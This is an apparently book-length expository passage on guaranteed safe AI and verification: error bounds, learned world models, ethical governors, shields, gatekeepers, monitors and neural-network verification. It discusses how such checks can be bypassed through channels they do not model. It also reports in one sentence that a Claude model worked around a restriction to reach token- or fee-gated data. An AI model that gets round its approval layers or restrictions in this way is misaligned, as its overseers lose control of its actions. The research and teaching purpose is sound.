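The formula also assumes that the limit ε still holds after a run of correct steps. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 steps goes wrong, at a random time. Each step has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, but the model is certain to be wrong once during the week, so the probability of a week without errors is 0, not 0.37. The formula fails because the longer the model goes without an error, the more likely the next step is to be wrong. Without any assumption about how errors are related, the safe bound is 1 − nε. This is 0 for ε = 0.0001, but for ε = 0.000001 it is 0.99, the same as the formula gives. The guarantee therefore depends less on how errors are related when ε is very small.

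In another respect, the bound is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a disaster, including errors that do H2 no harm, such as getting the colour of the curtains wrong.

There are other ways to obtain ε besides counting errors. A mathematician might prove that a simple model stays close to a more detailed one, but the result is only as good as the detailed model. Bayesian induction assigns probabilities to the theories somebody included, and these add up to 1 even if the true theory is missing. Developers can also reduce n. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. If ε is 0.0001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.90, but over ten such periods in a row it falls back to 0.37 unless people correct the model between periods.

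### Is there enough science to build on?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete sets of rules that a prover would need, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Any guarantee would therefore apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes this passage and tries to answer it. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance lander, which put a rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the lander would reach the ground intact or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

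Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because its designers then have to convince everyone that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also criticizes the idea, which he attributes to Tegmark and Omohundro, that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists have not yet identified all the DNA and RNA in the human body.

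Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. They assume that a biosafety board lists the safe sequences and the machine only has to refuse everything else. The proof then needs no biology, because it covers only how the machine compares two strings of letters and how it is protected against tampering. He added that engineers, such as chip makers, already use models and design rules to simplify a complicated world. This is a good answer for the narrow proposal, but the board still has to know which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a new sequence has to wait for its approval.

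It does not exempt the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, from Hatfield-Dodds's objection. The objection applies in full to one of the paper's examples, a "bioengineering agent" that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. The agent's world model would cover the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, defends more ambitious models by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, the model is accurate even though it does not give the exact temperature. It also does not need every detail of the starting conditions. For safety, a model must include everything that could happen, but it may also include things that could not. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation.

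She applies the idea to viruses. To predict how often a patient will cough, scientists would have to simulate an entire body. But to show that a virus cannot infect anyone, she argues, they need only check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because the check errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

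This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it is unclear whether the check is sound. It examines pairs of proteins, but dengue virus can enter some immune cells with the help of a third protein, an antibody attached to the virus. A sequence that codes for a toxin would pass, because a toxin can harm people without infecting them. The calculation of whether two proteins interact would also need a guaranteed error bound. Biologists could extend the check to cover each of these cases, but not to cover mechanisms they don't know about.

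Another of Ammann's examples shows that a model can be good without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most human players, and losing an occasional point is acceptable in table tennis, but as she acknowledges, nobody had a certified bound on the simulation's error.

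In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the dangers of general AI when explaining why guarantees matter. The second complaint is more damaging because it does not depend on how fast science progresses. Ammann partly answers it by arguing that many narrow applications, such as secure software and protected power grids, would leave a dangerous AI system or a malicious person with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

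She also sees limits to the approach, which she thinks works best where scientists understand the domain well and chaotic dynamics do not dominate it. By this standard, two of the 2024 paper's examples look doubtful: a medical adviser that relies on a model of the human body, and an agent that designs geoengineering schemes using a model of the climate.

How much of the objections survives depends on the domain:

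| Domain | What the model has to cover | Do the objections hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The programming language and what an attacker can do | Hardly, except for faults in the hardware |
| DNA machine with an approved list | String comparison and physical tampering | Hardly for the check, but the board needs biology |
| Power grid | Electrical equipment and total demand | Partly |
| New drugs and new DNA | Human biology | Mostly |
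| Chatbots | The minds of individual users | Yes, and Ammann agrees |

Power grids are easier to model than nurses because individual choices average out. If each of a million households boils a kettle in a given minute with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that the total differs from 100,000 by more than 1,500 is below one in a million. The calculation fails at half-time in a cup final, when many households boil kettles at once, so the model has to include television schedules and anything else that makes people act together.

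Chatbots are difficult to model because their output influences the people whose possible behaviour the model has to bound. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested treating people as safe from any manipulative message shorter than a certain number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for that number. Until someone does, a model that covers everything people might do after reading a text will rule out almost nothing.

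### Learned models that a prover can use

In 2026, researchers built systems that learn the rules of a small world and then prove things about it. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, tested one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The system plays a game and writes its guesses about the rules as short Python programs. After each batch of moves, it tests every guess against every recorded move and must revise or drop any that fail before playing on. It then simplifies the surviving rules and translates them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

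In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and a player wins when every slot holds a tile of the matching colour. The system first wrote eleven separate descriptions of the buttons, then merged them into the single rule that pressing a button only rearranges the tiles, so no button changes the number of yellow tiles. If someone repaints the only yellow tile, no sequence of presses can win, and the system proved this without playing through the possibilities. This proof partly answers critics who think that a guarantee requires a complete simulation, since one fact that never changes can be enough if the rules are right.

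Learned rules are not always right. Pan and colleagues took two levels of another game and set the action budget just below the minimum cost of winning. In all six runs, the system proved that the level was impossible. Each proof relied on a minimum cost that the system had worked out, and this was correct in only four runs. In the other two, the system had learned wrong rules, so Lean accepted a valid proof of a false bound. The level was still impossible within the budget, but with a slightly larger budget, the same proof would have ruled out a winnable level. When the researchers revealed only that a cheaper win existed, the system revised its rules and found the correct minimum both times.

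Replacing "win" with "harm to a patient" turns this into a safety proof. A wrong bound would then mean that R2 can harm H2 in a way the proof has ruled out, and an accident might be the first sign of the error. Pan and colleagues show that their proofs hold in the real game if the model can reproduce every optimal winning sequence. This condition is close to Ammann's requirement that a model leave out nothing that could really happen, and nobody who has only the learned rules can be sure that they meet it.

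The games also suggest realistic values for ε. In two games, the final rules accepted every valid move in new sequences of random play. In a third, they accepted between 99.47% and 99.95%, depending on the test set. If the third game's rejection rates were error rates per step, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ over 1,000 moves would be between 0.005 and 0.61. The system could experiment freely in these deterministic worlds, and it took 24,604 actions across the 25 games, including exploration, whereas a hospital would not let a robot learn by trial and error which actions are fatal.

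A system with a perfect set of rules can still be wrong about the world, for example when a bottle has the wrong label. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as code that reproduces the dynamics of a symbolic environment exactly, so predictions add no error however many steps ahead they reach. Any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, which translates sensor readings into symbols.

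Outside games, a learned model also needs a measure of where people can trust it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use that route and the training data contain none. The paper proposes that the robot estimate the model's error separately for each region and update the estimates as it collects data, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. Existing error estimates are conservative and often assume that the robot has explored everywhere or that the data will not change, neither of which is true when a robot has just found a new route.

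## Checking actions before they are carried out

A robot can still take a shortcut marked as uncertified unless something stops it. An approval layer does this by sitting between a system and the world and letting an action through only if it passes a check. Researchers in machine ethics designed such layers in the late 2000s, and guaranteed safe AI relies on the same idea. The layer can be small enough for people to inspect, even if nobody understands the system that proposes the actions.

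### A governor for armed robots

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a layer for armed robots. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds.

The governor receives a proposed attack from the robot's control program, along with sensor data about the target and its surroundings. It turns the data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares these with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and the obligations from the rules of engagement alone. The attack goes ahead only if it meets four conditions:

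- The sensors have identified the target with enough certainty.
- No prohibition applies.
- At least one obligation requires the attack.
- Some choice of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians within a limit that depends on the target's military importance.

Otherwise the governor suppresses the attack and the robot continues its mission. The governor also reports the constraint responsible, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for another option. Because of the third condition, the robot does not fire just because it is permitted to. The 2009 report cites the 2006 Rensselaer paper as an example of how to write constraints in deontic logic, but the report's own prototype used a simpler logic without operators for obligation.

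Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside a zone where the drone was allowed to fire. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still die. The weapons data were hypothetical, so the scenarios show that the software applies its rules but not how often a real drone's information would be correct.

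The most serious objection to the design is that the sensors may miss the hospital. No statement about it would then reach the governor, no prohibition would apply, and the bomb might hit the building. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target identification a major assumption, which they believe will eventually hold despite the fog of war. Arkin's broader reply is that a robot has no need to defend itself, so it can put civilian lives ahead of its own survival, which few soldiers could do. His publisher, Routledge, says his book on the subject shows that the first steps towards robots that behave more ethically than soldiers are within reach. Soldiers are a sensible standard for comparison, since they also make terrible mistakes, but applying it would require error rates for both under similar conditions. Putting civilian lives first also wouldn't protect civilians whom the robot's sensors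 had mistaken for combatants.

### Ethics in the operating system

Arkin's governor is a component that engineers can add to an existing robot, so someone else can remove it. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its ethics software. In their main story, a hospital company installs another firm's "deep-empathy" module in its robots. One robot looks after a dying man whose young daughter will be left destitute. It comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells drugs to provide for his family, and the module determines that the robot should do the same.

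They propose that every robot's operating system include an "ethical substrate" between the sensors and motors and all higher-level programs. Every planned action would have to pass through it, and ideally every change to the software too. Each module comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, plus the facts it works from. The module itself can be a neural network, or even work by throwing darts at a wall. An automatic prover then looks for contradictions in the combined lists. In a simplified version of the story, it has these premises:

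1. The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
2. A second module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
3. To take care of someone who needs money, the robot must give them money. To give money it must have some, and to have some it must either sell drugs or do something legal.
4. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

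Modules that each pass a check on their own can together oblige the robot to do something forbidden. A standard prover can find the contradiction, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the Rensselaer method of 2006 only checked modules separately. If the substrate finds a contradiction while installing a module, it can discard that module, or it can look for the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction and send those changes to the affected modules.

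If a neural network tends to do things that its list omits, the prover misses that behaviour even though its reasoning about the list is correct. The substrate then has to catch each bad action as it comes up. The paper acknowledges that the robot architecture the group was working on in 2015 did not do this. That architecture consulted the ethics software only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so it did not check situations that looked harmless.

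A thief who can delete a program may also be able to replace an operating system, so Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, want to move the check into hardware that nobody can alter. They concede that this needs a longer discussion. Their example is an AI system that guards a gun. In one simulation, it proved in less than a second that the gun must lock, because firing would cut an innocent person off from all their goals. In another, it proved that a gun must stay usable, because shooting the attacker would save four police officers, but this took three seconds, which is a long time in a gunfight. The system must also work out what the person holding the gun intends, which is much harder than constructing the proof. And if a rule is mistaken, unalterable hardware would prevent anyone from correcting it.

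### Choosing the least bad plan

Blocking every option does not stop an aircraft whose brakes have failed. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore designed an agent for unmanned aircraft that ranks its options. The agent normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or a plan fails, it requests new ones from a route planner. The planner returns each plan with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If plans tie, it compares how many violations they have at each rank, starting with the highest.

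The paper works through three emergencies, based on discussions with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot:

| Emergency | Options, with the ranks of the concerns at risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left, into the runway lights (1, 2); right, towards a member of staff (1, 3); straight on, towards a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Turn left, against the rules (2); emergency landing (2, 3, 4); return to base (4) | Left, then back to base when that fails too |
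| Fuel runs low | Field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); field with people (2, 5); empty public road (2, 4) | Road |

The researchers then model-checked the agent's program in the second emergency. The other aircraft could appear or vanish at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. They verified four properties, one for each concern. Under each property, if the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

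This is an advance on the 2006 hospital proof, which assumed that the robots would comply, because here the model checker examined the program that makes the choice. But it verified only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, not what happens on the runway or in the air. The planner's lists of concerns were hard-coded for each emergency. If a list omitted a mechanic standing to the left of the runway, the agent would still turn left, and its choice would still be the most ethical one according to the list. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2016 journal paper, where they write that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

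*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applies the same kind of verification to a governor with a "consequence engine", which simulates the likely outcome of each option before the governor chooses. This removes the need for ready-made lists of concerns, but a bad simulation can still lead to a bad choice, even if the selection procedure works perfectly.

People may also dispute the ranks. The agent ranks the risk of hitting people as worse than the risk of hitting power lines, but someone might object if the lines supply a hospital. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) argues that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. The paper calls for a more systematic way to decide which properties such a system should have.

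### Shields for learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a layer called a shield between the learner and its environment. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The other checks each action the learner chooses and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

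Designers compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. Suppose robot R2 pushes a heavy trolley along a corridor five squares long with a stairwell at the end. Its state consists of its distance from the stairwell (5 to 1) and its speed (0, 1 or 2 squares per step). At each step it can slow down by 1, hold its speed or speed up by 1, and then it moves at the new speed. It falls if the distance reaches 0. The shield follows by backward induction, which means working back from the accident:

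1. Mark the stairwell as lost.
2. Mark every state in which all of R2's actions lead to something lost. There is only one, distance 1 at speed 2, because even if R2 slows down to speed 1 it goes over the edge.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. Here the procedure stops at once, because in every other state R2 can still save itself by slowing down or standing still.
4. Block every action that leads from one of the remaining states to a lost one.

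This gives seven blocked pairs of state and action:

| Distance | Speed | Blocked action | Result without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Speed up | Falls at once |
| 1 | 1 | Hold speed | Falls at once |
| 1 | 1 | Speed up | Falls at once |
| 2 | 1 | Speed up | Falls at once |
| 2 | 2 | Hold speed | Falls at once |
| 3 | 1 | Speed up | Reaches distance 1 at speed 2 and falls at the next step |
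| 3 | 2 | Hold speed | Reaches distance 1 at speed 2 and falls at the next step |

The shield allows the other 26 pairs. A check that looked only one step ahead would catch the first five dangers in the table and miss the last two.

Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another remaining state. So if R2 starts in one of these states, it never falls, even if the allowed actions are chosen by a neural network nobody understands, a random number generator or a system trying to make it fall. No one has to verify the network. The compliance premise of 2006 is reduced to the assumption that the shield, sensors and brakes work as the model describes.

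Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct in this sense and interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, it could make a violation unavoidable. Their main example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 6 litres can flow in during that time while nothing flows out, so the shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This shield took less than a second to compute, and shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car took two seconds or less.

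In these experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. But a shielded learner may never learn to avoid danger, because the shield replaces its unsafe choices with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep this kind of shield in place after training. A hospital that trained R2 with a shield and then removed the shield might find that R2 had never learned to brake.

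The guarantee also depends on the environment behaving as the model assumes. The calculation counts any departure from the model as a success for the shield, since a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. In the corridor, the model assumes that R2 slows down whenever it tries to. If someone spills water on the floor and the wheels slip, R2 can fall even though the shield has blocked every action it should have.

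### Allowing a small risk

The designers could add the wet floor to the model. Suppose each attempt to slow down fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the speed unchanged. A shield that has to rule out every possible fall must treat every state in which R2 is moving as unsafe, since slowing down could fail every time, so it can never let R2 set off. But if R2 started from rest at distance 5, moved one square and then tried to stop, it would fall only if slowing down failed four times in a row, a probability of one in 100 million.

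The obvious remedy is to allow a small risk, as the specifications of guaranteed safe AI do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. It proves, however, that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every system within the limit and avoid interfering with any system that already meets it.

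A variant of their proof applies to the hospital. Each night, a rota sends R2 to the east or the west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut on which R2 falls with probability 0.02, and the limit on the risk of a fall is 0.01 per night. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one wing runs a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is acceptable. A robot that would take it in either wing runs a risk of 0.02. When R2 heads for the shortcut in the east wing, the shield cannot observe what R2 would have done in the west wing. If the shield allows both shortcuts, a robot that would take either one exceeds the limit, and if it blocks one of them, it interferes with a robot whose risk was acceptable.

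Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that start with only the safest actions and add others one at a time, as long as the worst combination of allowed actions stays within the limit. If such a shield allows the east shortcut, it has to block the west one permanently. It also has to wait until the night is over to add an action. If it updated during the night, it would allow the east shortcut on nights in the east wing and the west shortcut on nights in the west wing, and the risk would be 0.02 again.

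One test compared several shields on a grid of five by three squares with slippery patches and a pit. An agent that ignored safety fell into the pit 12.5% of the time, so it already met a limit of 20%. With that limit, the classical shield still allowed only 2% of the agent's actions, whereas two of the new shields allowed 94% and 97%. With a limit of 10%, the new shields allowed about 20%. An agent that moved at random fell 73.3% of the time without a shield and 10% of the time behind one of the new shields with the 10% limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, an earlier, heuristic kind of shield allowed everything a greedy agent did, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time. Even the slowest of the new shields handled more than 700 checks per second, so speed was not a problem.

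All these figures assume that the designers know the environment's probabilities exactly. Later work includes *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes up the case where the model must be learned. Heck and colleagues also mention a 2025 method that trains a neural network to separate safe from unsafe actions. This makes shields usable where nobody can write a model, but the check then contains a learned model too, so people can no longer inspect it the way they can inspect the table of seven blocked pairs.

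### Gatekeeper, monitor and backup

In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier takes the place of the governor or shield. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to approve any output before it can affect the world. ARIA calls its version a gatekeeper. The output might be a single action, a long plan or a whole program, and the check can happen before deployment or while the system runs.

The gatekeeper examines what an AI system sends to the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with older proposals to "box" a powerful system by limiting the channels through which it can act, for example by denying it an internet connection.

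They also deal with the wet-floor problem more directly than the 2017 shield did. A monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong and can disable the AI system if it finds any. Disabling a system that is driving a car is dangerous, so a trustworthy backup controller has to take over and bring the car to a safe state. The backup only has to meet the car's core specification, and it relies on weaker assumptions about the environment. Heck and colleagues consider an existing engineering design of this kind, the simplex architecture, to be related to shielding. It protects learning-based systems with a fail-safe mechanism.

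Such a backup helps only if it detects the error while R2 still has room to stop. Suppose R2 has an emergency brake that always stops it within one square, and a monitor that triggers the brake when R2 fails to slow down as predicted. If R2 enters the corridor at distance 5 and speed 2 and its first attempt to slow down fails, it is at distance 3, and the brake stops it at distance 2. If the first failure comes at distance 2 and speed 2, R2 goes over the edge in that same step, and the monitor detects the error only as R2 falls. The original shield allows R2 to reach that state. To make the backup useful, the designers have to block more actions so that R2 always has room to stop after one failed attempt to slow down.

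Some tasks have no safe state to fall back on. A delivery robot can stop in a corridor, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient with an open wound. The agent designed by Dennis and colleagues handles these situations better than a simple veto because it always picks an action, but the only guarantee is that no other option looked better.

An approval layer also protects only against actions that pass through it. Arkin's governor checks lethal responses, so a drone could send the coordinates of a hospital to an artillery unit without triggering a check. The corridor shield controls R2's speed. If R2 can also talk, it might ask a visitor to push the trolley the last few squares, and the table of blocked actions has no entry for that. The proof holds for any system behind the shield, but it covers only the actions in the model. Designers can add speech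 to the model, but then they have to bound what people will do in response. They can instead remove R2's loudspeaker, which is a form of boxing. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of boxing method open, but a gatekeeper needs one wherever the system has a channel that the world model omits.

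## What changes when the constrained system is a learned model

The 2006 hospital proof assumed that each robot does what it ought to do. Engineers could ensure this in a rule-based robot by having its control program derive every action from the ethical code. A trained network does not derive its actions this way, and a rule its developers wrote is at most one influence on its weights. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, for example, how the company's model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.

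With a learned model, developers must either enforce compliance, as shields and gatekeepers do, or show that the model complies. Enforcement covers only the actions that pass through the approval layer, so there is good reason to show that the model complies as well. To do this, researchers have tried verifying the network itself, training a certificate alongside it, replacing it with ordinary code, and having it produce a proof of each answer.

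None of these methods yet gives a guarantee for the general conduct of a large language model. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus* that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". The statement is mild, but the document's planning committee included Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the GS AI paper a year earlier, and more than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the conference that discussed it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem, despite significant efforts over the last years".

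### Verifying the network itself

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, usually with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 0.1 and 0.6 give a sum of −0.4, so the output is 0.

Suppose a tiny network steers robot R2 back to the middle of a corridor. Its input x is R2's distance to the right of the centre line in metres, between −1 and 1. It has two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output y = h₁ + h₂ is the speed of the correction. The hospital wants proof that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand positions would leave out all the positions between them. Bound propagation instead sends the whole range through the network at once:

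1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. h₁ and h₂ therefore each lie between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is sound but too loose to prove the property. It allows for both units reaching 1 together, which would require R2 to be at both edges of the corridor at once. Two methods lower the bound to 1, which is enough to prove the property. The first bounds each unit by a straight line instead of a constant. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves an upper bound of 1 on y. The second splits the range of x. If x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1, and if x is at most 0, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1.

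Large networks usually need both straight-line bounds and splitting units into "on" and "off" cases. The bounds become looser from layer to layer, and splitting every unit in a network with 300 units can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, and they also search for counterexamples.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett (who later co-wrote the GS AI paper) and colleagues, was an early landmark. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units and put off splitting them for as long as possible. The main test was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some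 never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, either proving the property or finding a counterexample within the limit of 116 seconds for each problem.

The competition's other problems show how far the tools now reach:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
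| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range when sensor readings vary | 62 of 62 |
| Generator of road images, joined to a network that judges them | 500,000 to 68 million | The vehicle appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Photo classifier with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |

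The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Size is evidently not the only difficulty, since the largest road-image network is far larger than any of the photo classifiers but has only five inputs that can vary, compared with their 3,072. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Even much smaller classifiers can take a lot of computing time to verify. In one set of 60,000 tasks, drawn from six networks trained to be easier to prove robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. One of these networks labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label would stay correct under small changes to the pixels for only 66% of the images.

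A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such results, after a late bug spoilt its counterexamples, and the winner had one. The runner-up had none, although its makers had built it largely by instructing an AI coding tool over two months. The organisers cannot always tell when a tool is wrong, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. If a tool claims to have proved a property that has one of these counterexamples, the organisers know the tool is wrong.

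Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to produce a proof that outsiders can audit. The competition does not yet require such a proof when a tool reports that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, a hospital that relies on such a report has to trust the whole verification tool, not just a proof checker of a few hundred lines.

Rounding causes a further gap, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds at every step. The hospital could have asked for proof that R2's correction speed never exceeds 1. That is true in exact arithmetic, but in a larger network a rounding error could still push the output to 1.0000001. A safety margin such as the one between 1 and 1.5 is usually large enough to cover such errors. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because a tolerance for rounding meant that two contradictory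 answers could both count as correct.

The competition's closest benchmark to a chatbot is safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then sorts the sentences into two classes. One of the benchmark's two datasets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence in the class of interest, the researchers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box around the rewordings' numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or establish that the next user's wording will fall inside the box.

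Tools can also handle small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One of the competition's benchmarks contains two that classify images with about 60% accuracy. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Members of the team behind NeuralSAT, another tool, have begun studying methods for large GPT models. But even a verifier that could handle billions of weights would need a formula for the property it checks, and nobody has one for harmful medical advice.

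### How hard is verification?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a property. This means that a computer can check a proposed violation quickly, by running the network on the input, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

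A benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester makes the connection concrete. It translates instances of 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for the variables satisfies every clause. A simple version of the translation works like this:

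1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. Each clause becomes a unit. The clause above becomes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.
4. Two more units per variable make a second output positive if any input is a fraction. Without them, setting every variable to 0.5 would appear to satisfy every formula.

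The first output can be at least 1 while the second is at most 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness alone does not determine how slow the worst cases must be. For more precise estimates, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Through a translation like Manino's, this would have meant that a verifier's worst-case running time must also grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

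In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model found. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

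The refutation does not give engineers a faster verifier either. Manino's translation turns formulas into networks. To use the new algorithm on a network, engineers would have to translate the other way, expressing all the network's arithmetic as clauses, which would take a great many extra variables. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for two classic problems, Subset Sum and the Travelling Salesman. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

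Verification can be fast in practice even though the problem is NP-complete. The ACAS Xu checks went from days to less than two minutes because the networks engineers care about are rarely the worst cases and the tools now avoid most of the splitting. Even an ideal algorithm would not help with harmful advice, though, because no one has a formula that defines it.

### Training a certificate with the controller

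The checks described so far cover a single output, but R2 can have an accident after a long series of individually reasonable movements. A barrier function extends a one-step check to any number of steps. It assigns a number to every state so that three conditions hold:

- Every starting state has a number of 0 or less.
- Every dangerous state has a number above 0.
- From any state with a number of 0 or less, the controller's next action leads to another such state.

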